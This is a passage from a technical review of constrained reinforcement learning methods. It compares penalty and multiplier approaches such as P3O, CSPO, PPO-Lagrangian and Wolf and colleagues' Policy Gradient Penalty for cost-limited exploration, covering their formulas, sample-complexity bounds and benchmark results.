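On Hopper, P3O had a return of 1,255 with a cost of 24.4. Its return was about twice PPO-Lagrangian's but a quarter less than CSPO's. On HalfCheetah, FOCOPS did better than CSPO, with a return of 2,871 and a cost of 20.3.

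With the exterior penalty, cost was well below the limit on the running tasks. This is consistent with a penalty that still acts below the limit, but CSPO had an even lower cost on Hopper, although its squared-hinge penalty is zero below the limit.

CSPO also recovered quickly from violations on PointGoal, returning to the limit after 3.1 epochs on average, compared with 7.1 for PPO-Lagrangian. The paper's table of recovery times omits P3O and the exterior penalty, so it provides no direct evidence that CSPO recovers faster than a pure penalty method.

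### Separating the hinge from the rest

The most direct test of the hinge would be to remove it from P3O and keep the critics, clipping and rescaling the same. Without the max(0, ·), the penalty becomes κ times the predicted cost plus a constant, so cost has a fixed weight. The test would need a range of weights, because a fixed weight of 20 on rescaled advantages would probably teach the agent to avoid cost altogether. The main comparisons in these papers are instead between whole algorithms, which differ in several ways at once.

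In the CSPO comparison, the tuning parameter for P3O was κ = 20 on every task, while the one for CSPO was α = 0.85 for running and 0.3 for navigation. Setting CSPO's α automatically from the size of the violation controlled costs about as well but didn't consistently improve the reward.

P3O and IP3O both use a penalty weight of 20, but the two weights aren't comparable. IP3O's formula divides the predicted change in cost by 1−γ, while P3O's multiplies the measured violation by 1−γ. With γ = 0.99, a weight of 20 in IP3O equals a weight of 2,000 in P3O.

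The two algorithms also clip the cost term differently. Gao and colleagues print a formula that takes the smaller of the clipped and unclipped terms, while P3O takes the larger. In their formula, making a costly action more likely stops raising the estimated cost once the action's probability has risen by 20 per cent, whereas in P3O's the estimate keeps rising. Comparing the two algorithms therefore tests the clipping and the shape of the penalty together.

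CSPO with α = 0 is the same as PPO-Lagrangian, so the difference between CSPO's results and PPO-Lagrangian's measures the effect of the added correction. Without the scaling by ‖∇g‖², CSPO resembles APPO, an earlier method that adds a quadratic penalty to a multiplier. But APPO's penalty starts before the policy reaches the limit, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the scaling. The ablation of the kink by Gao and colleagues comes closest to testing the hinge's shape, but it covers one task and three runs.

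### A pseudo-reward from estimated visit counts

P3O needs only one extra number from each batch because its reward is already additive. Wolf and colleagues study a harder case, in which the agent has no reward and should explore as widely as possible within a cost limit. Their objective is the entropy of the occupancy measure, which is highest when the agent spreads its visits evenly.

In each round, their Policy Gradient Penalty method counts the discounted visits in a batch to estimate the occupancy measure ν. It then differentiates the objective and the penalty at that estimate, which gives a pseudo-reward for every state and action. For the entropy, this is −log ν(s, a) − 1, so rarely visited pairs earn more. The penalty is a squared hinge, β([⟨c, ν⟩ − d]+)², and its contribution to the pseudo-reward is

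−2β · [⟨c, ν⟩ − d]+ · c(s, a).

The method treats the sum as an ordinary reward and estimates the policy gradient from the same batch.

The cost weight in this formula is proportional to the measured violation. With β = 50, a violation of 0.05 gives a weight of 5 and a violation of 0.01 gives a weight of 1, whereas the exact penalty would apply κ to both. A small error in the estimate therefore changes the weight only slightly, which helps Wolf and colleagues bound the bias from reusing the batch. However, the squared hinge leaves the policy over budget, by 0.03 if the multiplier is 3 and β = 50. For problems that are already nonsmooth, Wolf and colleagues find the plain hinge easier to analyse.

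To bring both the entropy and the average violation within ε of their targets, they increase β in proportion to 1/ε. The number of updates then grows as 1/ε² and the number of episodes per update as 1/ε⁴, apart from logarithmic factors. The total number of episodes is of order 1/ε⁶, so halving ε takes about 64 times as many. They expect the true requirement to be lower.

The guarantee covers the final policy's distance from the global optimum, which is stronger than what Yang and colleagues prove at the same rate. But it requires finite sets of states and actions, and a policy whose parameters can be recovered locally from its visit counts. Wolf and colleagues verify that this recovery is possible for a softmax policy with separate parameters for every state.

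One paper compared a squared hinge penalty with a method that adapts a multiplier, after searching for the multiplier method's best settings. Each method was trained ten times in a grid world with a safety limit, and every policy from the last 1,000 epochs was checked. With the squared hinge, 97.2 per cent of these policies were at most 0.1 above the limit, compared with 65.3 per cent for the adapted multiplier. With a tolerance of 0.01, the figures were 92.4 and 51.0 per cent. Because of these tolerances, a policy trained with the squared hinge can pass even if it settles slightly over the limit.

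The second test was to swing up a pole on a cart without letting the cart move too far, with five runs per method. Over the last 500 epochs, 96.9 per cent of the penalty method's policies were within 0.1 of the limit, against 70.0 per cent for the adapted multiplier. Its policies kept the pole up for more than 60 steps in 86 per cent of cases, against 42 per cent for the multiplier's. These results favour a penalty over an adapted multiplier for exploration, but they don't cover the plain hinge or a task with a reward.

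Wolf and colleagues also varied β in the grid world. Once β was large enough to enforce the limit, increasing it further had little effect on the final entropy but slowed training. The agent needed about 3,500 epochs to converge with β = 0.1, 5,000 with β = 1 and 10,000 with β = 100.
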